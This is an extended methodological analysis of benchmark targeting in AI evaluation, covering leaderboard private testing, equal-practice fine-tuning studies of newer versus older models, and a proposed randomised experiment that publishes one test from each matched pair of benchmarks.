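LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals for the identical models overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is true, but a company can benefit from noise by picking the version with the highest rating. If the margin of error is about 21 points either way, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will be rated about 21 points too high on average. This advantage is small, equivalent to winning 53% of contests against an equal opponent, but it is enough to pass several models in a crowded ranking.

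Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but they report the result inconsistently. In one place they say that testing 10 versions raises the best rating by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

The number of submissions is an imperfect measure of targeting. LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, says developers can submit as many versions as it has capacity to test, and that large companies submit more because they develop more models. Meta's 27 versions may therefore partly reflect its size. Most benchmarks have no record of submissions, because developers can run them privately. For example, a developer can run GPQA Diamond many times on its own computers without anyone else knowing.

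The company, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Arena (2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that a model it rates before release is identical to the one they will release. If the model isn't public within two weeks of the score, Arena takes it off the leaderboard. If Arena published the date and developer of every private test, researchers would have a much better record of targeting than they have for most benchmarks.

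### An experiment with different doses

Private testing also gives companies data, because they can keep the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues tested how useful this data is by training three copies of a small Cohere model. The training differed only in how much of the data came from Chatbot Arena, with general training examples making up the rest. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge:

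| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Because the researchers set the doses themselves, good scores can't have led to more targeting. The first 30 percentage points of Arena data added 0.89 logits, but the next 40 added only 0.29. If targeting usually has diminishing returns like this, the equation with a constant c is wrong, and going from no targeting to a little matters more than going from some to a lot.

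Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU mainly tests academic knowledge, so the models may have become better at conversation in general without learning more facts. Testing them on conversation prompts from outside Arena would help to settle this. Singh and colleagues also trained only one model per mixture, and their experiment measures the effect targeting can have, not how much companies do it. LMArena, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, calls it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people.

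### Scores that are higher than expected

A model that is much better at one benchmark than at others may owe this to targeting. The Claude models' better-than-predicted results on SWE-bench Verified are an example. In the statistical model that Ho and colleagues use, the surplus is:

surplus = logit(score) − α × (C − D)

Anyone can calculate this surplus from public scores, but it is an imperfect measure of targeting because it can also come from luck or from a real strength, such as a company's long experience with code.

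The measure is also circular if we use it to explain the score. Suppose two models are equally capable overall and both are predicted to score 50% on a benchmark, but one scores 60% and the other 50%. The first has a surplus of 0.4 logits. If we call that surplus "targeting", targeting would appear to explain the higher score even if the difference were entirely luck, because we calculated it from the score.

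Targeting benchmarks also affects the estimate of general capability, C. Ho and colleagues left out systems that developers had heavily optimised for a single benchmark, such as special scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified, partly because these could misrepresent general capability. It is harder to correct for a developer that targets every benchmark equally, because its systems will look more capable overall, with no surplus on any one benchmark.

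If C is calculated from other benchmarks, the score being studied does not affect C, but the surplus still depends on that score. A researcher could measure the surplus on half of the questions and use the other half as the outcome. This removes the effect of luck on individual questions, but a real strength in the subject would raise scores on both halves and still look like targeting. It is better to use the surplus as the outcome and measure targeting from something other than scores, such as announcements or submissions. How much a model improves with extra practice may also indicate how much practice it has already had.

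### Do widely used benchmarks saturate sooner?

The study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues included something close to a dose-response test. They expected older and more widely adopted benchmarks to saturate faster, and the most cited ones were indeed more saturated. But older benchmarks have had more time to collect citations and for models to improve. After controlling for age, the researchers found no significant association between saturation and any of their three measures of adoption:

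| Measure of adoption | Rank correlation with saturation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Growth in citations | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Appearances in technical reports | 0.05 | 0.73 |

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's total exposure over time matters more than its popularity. But age is an ambiguous measure of exposure, because models improve every year and old benchmarks would saturate even if nobody aimed at them.

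The results are also too imprecise to show that targeting has no effect. The p-values imply that the correlations come from around 50 benchmarks, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.07 to 0.47 for citations and −0.23 to 0.33 for technical reports. The true correlation would have to be at least about 0.4 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Noisy measures make this worse. Citations come mostly from academics, who may like a benchmark that companies ignore, and the saturation index is a poor guide to speed. Suppose real targeting accounts for half of the variation in a measure of adoption, and real differences in progress account for 60% of the variation in the index. A true correlation of 0.4 would then shrink to:

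0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.22

That happens to equal the figure for citations, and detecting it reliably would take about 160 benchmarks.

Because of its five-report minimum, the study also included few benchmarks that companies ignore, so it had almost no comparison group.

Counts of appearances are also flawed because developers stop reporting a benchmark once it no longer separates the best models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 reports a score on MMLU or MATH-500. Saturation may therefore reduce a benchmark's appearances, which could hide a real effect of targeting on saturation. But the paper cautions that companies also omit benchmarks because of cost or marketing.

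### When good scores come first

Selective reporting can also create a correlation even when targeting has no effect. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that companies can publish a model's scores on the benchmarks where it does well and omit the rest. The score then causes the announcement, the reverse of what a dose-response study assumes.

This could easily produce a large false effect. Suppose a developer tests a new model on ten benchmarks, none of which it has targeted, and the results scatter randomly around the level expected from the model's general capability, with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits. If the developer announces only the best three results, those will on average be 0.43 logits above the expected level, and the other seven will be 0.18 below it. A researcher who treated the announcements as a sign of targeting would wrongly conclude that targeting added 0.6 logits, twice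 what a release might add in a year in the earlier examples.

### Measuring targeting before the scores

Researchers can avoid this by measuring targeting first and scores later. They would start with a list of newly released benchmarks, chosen before anyone knows which will become popular. The benchmark papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, would be a good source because they include many benchmarks that companies will ignore.

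For the first six months after each benchmark's release, the researcher would record which developers mention it, submit models to its leaderboard or describe training for it. These records would then be final. From nine months to two years after the release, the researcher would run every developer's new models on every benchmark on the list under the same conditions, so companies couldn't influence the results by choosing which scores to publish. The researcher would also need to score models from before the release to know where each developer started.

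Recording targeting separately for each developer allows a more convincing comparison than one number per benchmark. Suppose developer A announced a score on benchmark P in the first six months, while developer B showed no interest in either P or Q. Their scores then rise by these amounts, in logits, from the last model before the release to a model a year and a half after it:

| | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
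|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Developer B | 1.6 | 1.5 |

A improved by 0.4 logits more on P than on Q, and B by 0.1 more. The difference of 0.3 logits is the estimated effect of A's targeting. This comparison removes the effects of A's general progress and of any new training method that helped both developers equally on P. It also removes any effect of P's release that both developers shared, so it estimates only the effect of targeting, which is part of the release effect. If B had quietly trained for P too, the estimate would be too small.

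A developer may still announce a result early because its score was good. If A announced its result on P because its first model after the release scored well by luck, that model would be a bad starting point. The next model would probably benefit less from luck, so A's later progress would look too slow. In the example with ten benchmarks, if half of the 0.43-logit surplus was luck, the next model's gain would look about 0.2 logits too small. Starting from a model that predates the release, as in the table, avoids this problem. That choice doesn't help if A announced its result because it has an unusually strong mathematics team, whose models would have improved faster on P anyway.

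Announcements by competitors may be a better measure in that case, since they don't depend on the strength of A's own team. If A's scores on P start to rise faster after three rivals begin advertising theirs, competition is a plausible explanation. This isn't conclusive either, because customers could have started to demand the skill from every developer at once.

A useful check is to test whether announcements in 2026 predict improvements in 2025, which they can't have caused. If they do so as well as announcements in 2025 predict improvements in 2026, the apparent effect of targeting probably comes from companies advertising what they were already good at.

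The study would have to be large. If each score has a random error of 0.4 logits, a comparison like the one in the table, which uses eight scores, has a standard error of 1.1 logits. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 logits would take about 110 independent comparisons, and more in practice because many comparisons would share models. No published study seems to have tried this, but Baack and colleagues have released their data on which developers highlighted which benchmarks in 2025. A researcher could run 2026 models on those benchmarks, including the 146 that only one developer used.

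## How much of newer models' lead remains when every model gets the same practice?

Outsiders rarely know how much practice a developer has given its models on questions like a benchmark's. They can still check whether practice explains a newer model's lead by giving every model the same extra practice and then retesting them all. If the newer model was ahead only because it had practised more, its lead should disappear, so a lead that remains probably has another cause.

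In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave 56 models the same extra practice. Newer models had done much better on MMLU and GSM8k than older models trained with the same amount of compute, but after the practice there was no detectable difference. The models all came out between March 2021 and June 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning models.

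### The lead at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task (as opposed to the test items) acceptable, or at least unavoidable. In late 2023, developers began to describe such methods in their technical reports. The Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo teams included instructions paired with responses in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its pretraining data to look more like questions and answers. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their mixture of pretraining data partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks.

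The researchers therefore divided the models at November 2023, which left about 20 in the newer group. They used only base models, which have had no further training after pretraining. They estimated each model's training compute as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in its training text. By this formula, Llama 3 8B and the older Llama 2 70B used similar amounts of compute, because the smaller model trained on over seven times as much text.

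They then fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + error

A is the model's accuracy, C is its training compute, and r is the score from random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches c, after which accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. If the equation predicts 45% for an older model and θ is 7 percentage points, it predicts 52% for a newer model with the same compute.

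The estimated lead, θ, was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8k. For scores around 50%, these leads are about 0.3 and 0.8 logits, at least as large as the 0.3-logit release effect in the earlier examples.

### After the same practice

The researchers then fine-tuned every model, giving each a short extra round of training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8k, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Each model went through the material three times.

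Older models gained far more from practice than newer ones, and some that had been guessing improved by double digits. The gap between the two groups shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. Scores still varied from model to model after practice, so the gap didn't shrink because every model reached the same score. The equation still explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8k scores, nearly all of it through compute.

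The result also held for 36 chat models, which developers had already trained to follow instructions. Among these, the newer models' lead fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8k.

The fine-tuning may have harmed the newer models. At the standard learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, accuracy fell for several of them, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers used a rate ten times lower for those. To check that they hadn't favoured the older models, they tried five rates on each newer model and kept the one that gave its best MMLU score, while older models kept their original rate. This moved the newer models from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead, but the difference was still not significant. They report this check only for MMLU.

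### Creating the lead and removing it

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving practice to only some models should also create a lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave copies of the older models practice by fine-tuning them, then compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8k, slightly more than the newer models' leads. After the copies and the originals both got the same further practice, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

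The researchers also changed the format of the questions. ARC, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag normally use a completion format. The model never sees a list of options, and its answer is whichever option it rates as the likeliest continuation of the question. MMLU instead lists four options and asks the model to pick one. The researchers tried both formats on all three benchmarks:

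| Benchmark | Gap in completion format | Gap with listed options | Gap with listed options, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

Only the gaps in the third column are statistically significant. Newer models did better only when they chose answers from a list, which suggests their lead came from practice at answering multiple-choice questions. If they had memorised the answers or knew more, they would probably have done better in both formats.

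Other research supports the idea that knowing a fact and choosing it from a list are separate skills. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when during training a model became able to retrieve facts in different formats. The model began to succeed at sentence completion after about 70,000 training steps, at multiple choice after 99,000, and at a negated version of multiple choice after 868,000.

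### How much of the lead goes through practice?

To put a number on this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that works through some intermediate cause and a part that doesn't. They assume that a model's date influences its compute and how much it practised, that compute may influence practice too, and that all three influence accuracy. Nobody can observe how much each model had practised, but fine-tuning is supposed to bring them all to the same level. This allows two regressions:

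accuracy after practice = (curve in log C) + ψ × N + error

accuracy before practice − accuracy after practice = (another curve in log C) + φ × N + error

ψ is the direct effect, the lead that remains when practice is equal. φ is the indirect effect, the lead that came through practice. Suppose an older model goes from 45% to 55% with practice, and a newer one with the same compute goes from 52% to 55%. They end up level, so the direct effect is zero. The older model gained 10 points and the newer one only 3, so the indirect effect is 7 points, the whole of the original lead.

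The actual estimates, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| | Indirect effect, through practice | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.071 (0.018) | −0.004 (0.009) |
| GSM8k | 0.168 (0.032) | 0.000 (0.032) |

An effect of 0.01 is one percentage point. Practice therefore accounts for essentially all of the lead in these estimates, but the GSM8k estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from about −6 to +6 points, so newer models could have had a real advantage as large as a third of their original lead without the study detecting it.

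### Two assumptions about practice

The analysis assumes that practice eventually stops helping. Suppose a newer model had already done the equivalent of 100,000 practice questions and an older one had done none. After another 100,000 each, the totals are 200,000 and 100,000, so the two are equally prepared only if going from 100,000 to 200,000 adds nothing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that older models did catch up, which is some evidence that they had reached the point where more practice doesn't help. That seems reasonable, since otherwise the newer models should have stayed ahead, unless the older ones had some other advantage that offset the difference in practice.

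The analysis also assumes that fine-tuning a finished model resembles what developers do during pretraining. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and accuracy. It was right 65% of the time for MMLU and 74% for GSM8k. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned copies, it was right only 52% of the time on each benchmark, about the same as guessing. But the classifier wasn't very good at telling the original groups apart on MMLU either, and two models can have the same score for different reasons.

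Practice during pretraining can also be much broader than a set of exercises. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks ordinary documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of the text. A model trained on this text could learn facts needed to answer the test questions as well as the test's format. Fine-tuning an older model on unrelated multiple-choice questions wouldn't teach it those facts, so a lead that came from learning them should remain after the fine-tuning. No lead remained on MMLU, which suggests that learning facts in this way wasn't a large part of the newer models' lead.

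### Why this isn't a release effect

MMLU and GSM8k came out two to three years before the date that separates the older models from the newer ones. Nearly all the older models came out after both, so their developers could already have been responding to the benchmarks. The study therefore measures a change in how developers trained their models around the end of 2023.

Moving the cutoff date to September 2023 or January 2024 gives similar leads, which also disappear with practice. The same happens when models are grouped by training language instead of date. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8k, and practice removed both leads. The same method will presumably work on any two groups that differ in how much they have practised, whatever caused the difference.

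An indirect effect of 7 points could therefore be higher or lower than the effect of MMLU's release on scores. It would be too high if developers added question-and-answer data mainly to make their models more useful and would have done so without MMLU. It would be too low if MMLU had already led developers to give older models some practice, because the comparison leaves out any practice that older and newer models shared.

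The MMLU-Pro results show why it is hard to attribute such practice to one benchmark. This harder test, with ten options per question, came out in June 2024, the same month as the newest models in the study, so its release can't have influenced their training. Newer models still led on it by 3.6 points, or 13.7% of the gap between the best and worst models, nearly as much as the 15.3% on MMLU. Practice that developers had done for older tests, or for no particular test, also raised scores on MMLU-Pro.

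### Format or ability?

The argument that practice taught models the test's format is much stronger for MMLU than for GSM8k. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the practice questions for MMLU mostly test reading comprehension, while MMLU tests knowledge. Those practice questions can hardly have taught older models much law or chemistry.

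But practicing on 600,000 mathematics problems could also improve a model's mathematical ability. If newer models were ahead on GSM8k because their training had made them better at arithmetic, and the practice then taught older models the same arithmetic, the gap would close just as it did, even though the newer models' lead had been an ability gain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues can compare models fairly without separating these possibilities, but anyone who wants to know whether benchmarks speed up AI needs to separate them.

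Their results on five other benchmarks help a little. They tested the models they had already fine-tuned, without adapting the practice material to the new tests:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gap before practice | Gap after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, with ten options | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long texts | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
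| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

All five gaps were significant before practice, but only those on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 remained so afterwards. The researchers suggest that the practice material didn't fit these two tests well enough. Most of the practice questions had four options, so the models had barely practised choosing "E", "F" or "G". When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options per question, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 with practice and was no longer significant, which supports their explanation for that test.

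They have no such check for MATH Level 5, where they attribute the small change to differences in how equations are written. If practice on 600,000 problems had made the older models much better at mathematics in general, we would expect them to have caught up more on this test. The small change suggests that much of what the models learned was specific to problems like GSM8k's. Or they may have learned real mathematics that was too elementary to help with competition problems. Scores were also all below about 15%, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

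### Later work on equal practice

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, the same group (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later gave 61 models equal practice by fine-tuning them on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

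A single factor also accounted for more of the variation in scores, 86% instead of 70%. We would expect this if uneven practice had been distorting the original rankings, but also if fine-tuning makes every test measure the same thing, how easily a model learns from examples. In a blog post about the paper, *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang (2026) calls what the method measures "model potential", which isn't the same as what a model can do when people first use it. However, base models that predicted ordinary text better before any fine-tuning tended to rank higher afterwards (average τ of 0.78), so the new rankings aren't purely a product of the fine-tuning.

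This supports the claim that models differ in how much they have practised, but it doesn't replicate the 2025 result, because it mainly compares benchmarks rather than older and newer models at equal compute. The models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and all came out before 2025.

### Does it hold for reasoning models?

Wang and Heckel come closest to testing this. They compared Qwen2.5-Math, a small mathematics model, with versions that various teams had trained further to reason. They used the benchmark's own questions for practice instead of a separate practice set. They first trained a model by reinforcement learning on a single question with its answer. The model then answered each of the other questions many times without seeing the correct answers, and they rewarded the answer it gave most often to each question.

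Before this practice, the reasoning versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 27 points higher on average than the original, but afterwards the gap almost vanished. The 27-point gap may be exaggerated, because those scores came from other papers and not from tests under identical conditions. Models could also have fitted the particular test questions they practised on, but when Wang and Heckel trained models on only half of a benchmark, the models scored nearly the same on both halves.

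DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept a consistent lead. Its developers had trained it on solutions written by a much stronger model, a process called distillation. Wang and Heckel conclude that distillation can add reasoning ability that practice doesn't. The true lead may be larger than they found, since they limited answers to 3,072 tokens and reasoning models often write more.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found a similar difference using another method. It identified reasoning mechanisms in trained models and tried to activate them in the base models. This recovered about 76% of performance on average for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but far less for distilled models. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly teach a model when to use skills it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones.

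The gains from reinforcement learning may be more than familiarity with the test. Wang and Heckel's practice is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it may have given the original model the same ability that the other teams' training had. A better test is whether the gains carry over to other subjects. In one pair of models in *Breaking Barriers* (2025), reinforcement learning raised the score on MATH-500 from 8% to 77%, while the score on MedQA, a medical test, fell from 40% to 36%. That pair's original model already solved 81% of GSM8k, another mathematics test, so its 8% on MATH-500 probably reflects trouble with the answer format more than with the mathematics. Much of the 69-point gain may therefore be due to format.

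The 2025 finding still holds for the models it covered, and evidence from small reasoning models partly supports it. Nobody seems to have tested it on the leading models of 2026. Outsiders can't freely fine-tune most of these models, and many newer benchmarks have no training set.

### Using equal practice to study a release

Equal practice could fill a gap left by replica tests, which can't separate practice from ability. Suppose an older and a newer model used the same compute, and a researcher tests both on a public benchmark and its replica, then fine-tunes them on the same practice questions and repeats the replica:

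| | Older model | Newer model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Replica | 40% | 57% | 17 points |
| Replica, after the same practice | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

Three points of the newer model's lead are specific to the published items, 12 come from practice, and 5 may be a gain in ability. If the practice questions also improved ability, the 12 is too high and the 5 too low. The researcher would still need models from before the release to estimate the release's effect.

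Practice could also let researchers compare more of those earlier models, by raising scores that would otherwise be no better than guessing. In the 2025 study, models without practice did no better than guessing on MMLU until they reached about 10^22 FLOP of training compute. After 64,000 practice questions, models with about a twentieth of that compute beat guessing.

The main obstacles to giving every model the same practice are computing time and data. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 GPU hours, compared with 400 to test them. In an earlier version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) warned that many tasks may lack suitable practice data, and that it could be hard to correct for practice companies do on private data. The choice of data also affects scores. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked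 solutions, its MATH-500 score varied by over 16 points.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks come with training data so that evaluators can give every model the same practice. In a study of how a benchmark's release affects progress, publishing that data would be a mistake, because developers could also train on it, which would increase the release's effect. The benchmark's builders could instead keep the practice questions private and fine-tune the models themselves.

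## What would an experiment on benchmark release look like?

All the designs so far rely on scores from benchmarks whose builders chose when and how to release them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that no natural experiment keeps a set of benchmarks fixed while changing how much of it is secret. Researchers could run an experiment by writing many benchmarks and randomly choosing which to publish. Researchers in other fields have already randomised the publication of encyclopedia articles and news stories, and much of their method would apply here.

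### Publishing one test from each pair

Suppose a team picks 64 abilities, such as finding mistakes in proofs, reading circuit diagrams and spotting contradictions in contracts. For each ability, it writes 800 questions and splits them at random into 200 that it may publish and 600 that it will keep secret either way. Because the split is random, the secret questions test the same ability at about the same difficulty as the other 200.

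Next, the team scores existing models, including older ones, on 100 of the secret questions for each ability. It then pairs abilities on which models have similar scores and have been improving at similar rates. Ho and colleagues' statistical model can put all the tests on one scale, but they think it probably overestimates the difficulty of new tests on which few models have done well. Tests that several models can partly solve are therefore safer. Ideally, the same people write both tests in a pair, and customers care about the two abilities equally.

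The team then tosses a coin for each pair to decide which test to publish. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, used the same method to choose publication dates for news stories. Matching balances the factors researchers can foresee, and the coin toss keeps unforeseen developments, such as a new training method that suits proofs, from systematically favoring the published or unpublished tests. If one test in a pair leaks, the team can drop that pair and the remaining pairs stay balanced.

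The team publishes the 200 questions for the chosen ability, with a paper and a leaderboard, and doesn't reveal that the other test exists. Every six months, it scores all the newly launched models on the public questions and on 100 fresh secret questions for each ability. By the final round, the average gains might look like this:

| | Gain since release, in logits |
|---|---|
| Published tests, public questions | 3.1 |
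| Published tests, secret questions | 2.9 |
| Sealed tests, secret questions | 2.6 |

The item-specific gain is 3.1 − 2.9 = 0.2 logits. The remaining 2.9 − 2.6 = 0.3 logits of the release effect combine gains from practice and gains in ability. To separate these, the team could write a second secret test of each ability in a different format. For the proofs, the answer might be a referee's report instead of a line number.

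The sealed test has to measure something that publishing the other test doesn't improve. Writing two copies of a single test and publishing one at random would be much easier, but it can't measure an ability gain. If developers respond to the published copy by training their models to check proofs more carefully, scores on the sealed copy rise too. In the example, the published copy would gain 3.1 logits and the sealed copy 2.9, so the estimated effect would be 0.2 logits. The estimate would be the same if the ability gain were zero or ten times as large.

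### How many pairs?

For each pair, the researcher subtracts the sealed test's gain from the published test's gain on secret questions. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 logits across pairs, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 at the 5% level. The number of pairs is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² / 0.3² = 31.4

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The study needs about 32 pairs, or 64 abilities, plus a couple more pairs because the researcher must estimate the standard deviation from the same data. The standard deviation of 0.6 is a guess. If it were actually 0.8, the study would need 56 pairs.

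Testing more models is a poor substitute for adding pairs. Part of the standard deviation of 0.6 comes from luck with particular models and questions, which averages out over many models. The rest comes from differences in how fast abilities improve, since proofs and circuit diagrams won't improve at exactly the same rate even if nobody publishes anything. If the first part has a standard deviation of 0.33 and the second 0.5, they combine to give 0.6. Testing twice as many independent models would then halve the variance of the first part and reduce the number of pairs needed from 32 to 27. Even with unlimited models, the study would need 22 pairs.

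King and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale. Each of their experiments could affect millions of people, but they counted it as a single observation because everyone was exposed to the same news in the same week.

### How long should the experiment run?

A short experiment would miss most of the effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that publication raises the pace of progress by 0.3 logits a year, starting nine months after release:

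| Months since release | Effect in logits | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.075 | about 500 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 126 |
| 18 | 0.225 | 56 |
| 21 | 0.30 | 32 |
| 24 | 0.375 | 21 |

These figures assume that the standard deviation stays at 0.6, though it would probably grow as the abilities diverged. Waiting much longer also brings scores closer to the ceiling.

The researcher also needs new models from every major developer near the end. The appendix of *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* gives a rough idea of how often they arrive. For 20 benchmarks, its researchers found the dates on which each developer beat its own previous best score, then averaged the intervals between them:

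| Developer | Median interval, in months | Mean interval, in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Anthropic | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| xAI | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 5.2 |

A six-month window would therefore usually include at least one improved model from each company. Models launched between 18 and 24 months after a benchmark's release have an average date of around month 21, when the effect in the example reaches the 0.3 logits that 32 pairs can detect. The estimated intervals between improvements may be too short, because the calculation leaves out any benchmark on which a developer improved its score fewer than twice. OpenAI's mean interval is also much longer than its median, which suggests it went a long time without improving on a few of the benchmarks.

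### Experiments on publication

The closest precedent comes from chemistry. In *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley had PhD students write 43 articles on graduate-level topics that Wikipedia didn't cover. The researchers uploaded a random half, nearly all of them in January 2015, and held back the rest until the end of the experiment. To keep the two halves similar, they randomised within groups of articles that had the same author, branch of chemistry and type of topic.

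They then measured how closely the wording of journal articles resembled each Wikipedia article before and after the upload. Similarity rose by 0.12 percentage points more for the uploaded articles than for the held-back ones. Thompson and Hanley estimate that an uploaded article changed about one in 830 meaningful words in related papers.

Without the held-back articles, a simple before-and-after comparison would have found only a third of this effect. The journals' similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.04 points, while their similarity to the held-back articles fell by 0.08 points. Similarity to the uploaded articles would presumably have fallen by the same amount if they hadn't been uploaded. The study shows that researchers can detect the influence of publication on a whole field, although a change in wording isn't the same as faster scientific progress.

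Thompson and Hanley also ran a second wave with 45 articles on econometrics, but they left it out of their main analysis because the articles had so few readers that an effect would be too hard to detect. The chemistry articles averaged more than thirty times as many views.

King and colleagues worked with mostly small American news outlets. In each experiment, two to five outlets wrote articles on an agreed subject, and a coin toss determined which of two consecutive weeks they would publish in. The researchers found that publication increased social media discussion of the broader policy area by about 63% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week.

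They could compare two weeks of the same subject because readers quickly lost interest, with page views falling by about 96% between the first day and the sixth. But a benchmark's influence may last for years, so a researcher can't publish one, wait for its effect to wear off and then use the same ability as its own control.

In the news study, King and colleagues kept adding experiments until the result was statistically significant three times in a row, which took 35 experiments. Checking repeatedly makes false positives more likely, so they simulated 10,000 datasets with no real effect to see how often their rule would find one. Stopping early would save less in a benchmark experiment, because each wave of releases takes about two years to produce results.

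### What contests suggest about the direction of the effect

Publishing a benchmark also starts a contest, and experiments on contests show that more competition or information doesn't always help. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, note that a public leaderboard may discourage some competitors and encourage others. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, showed mathematically that in a contest with a fixed end date, a leaderboard can reduce both total effort and the expected winning result. Their laboratory experiment largely supported this.

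The effect can also depend on skill. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* used random assignment in 755 programming contests with 2,775 contestants. Most did worse against more competitors, but the most skilled did better. If AI developers respond similarly, publishing a benchmark could raise the best score while lowering the average. The researcher should therefore decide beforehand whether the best or the average score is the main outcome, and test for a slowdown as well as a speedup. The calculation of 32 pairs already allows for effects in either direction.

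In a randomised trial, Lemus and Marshall (2023, *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*) found that awarding prizes during a contest, depending on how it is going, can significantly improve the results. A benchmark team could attach prizes to a random half of its published tests to measure how stronger incentives affect progress on tests that are all public. But AI companies already compete for customers and investment worth far more than any prize the team could afford, so a small effect wouldn't show that they ignore benchmarks.

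### Ignored tests, leaks and spillovers

Developers may ignore some of the published tests, just as nobody paid attention to the econometrics articles. If developers aim at only half of the tests, the average effect falls from 0.3 to 0.15 logits and the study needs 126 pairs. Dropping the ignored tests afterwards would bias the result, because developers may ignore the tests on which they expect slow progress. Thompson and Hanley kept every uploaded article in their analysis, even if Wikipedia's editors had rejected it or merged it into another page. A benchmark team should likewise keep every published test in its analysis, and should choose skills that customers want so that developers are more likely to aim at the tests.

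Developers of closed models could also keep the sealed questions that the team sends them, which would make the effect look smaller. The team in the example therefore writes 600 secret questions per ability. It sends developers 100 new ones each time, which allows for a baseline, four rounds over two years and one spare round. Using only 100 questions at a time makes the results less precise, since a score of 50% then has a standard error of about 0.2 logits. The team could also ask developers not to retain its data, and test models with public weights on its own computers. If the difference between published and sealed tests were much larger for those models than for closed ones, one possible explanation would be that developers of closed models had kept the sealed questions.

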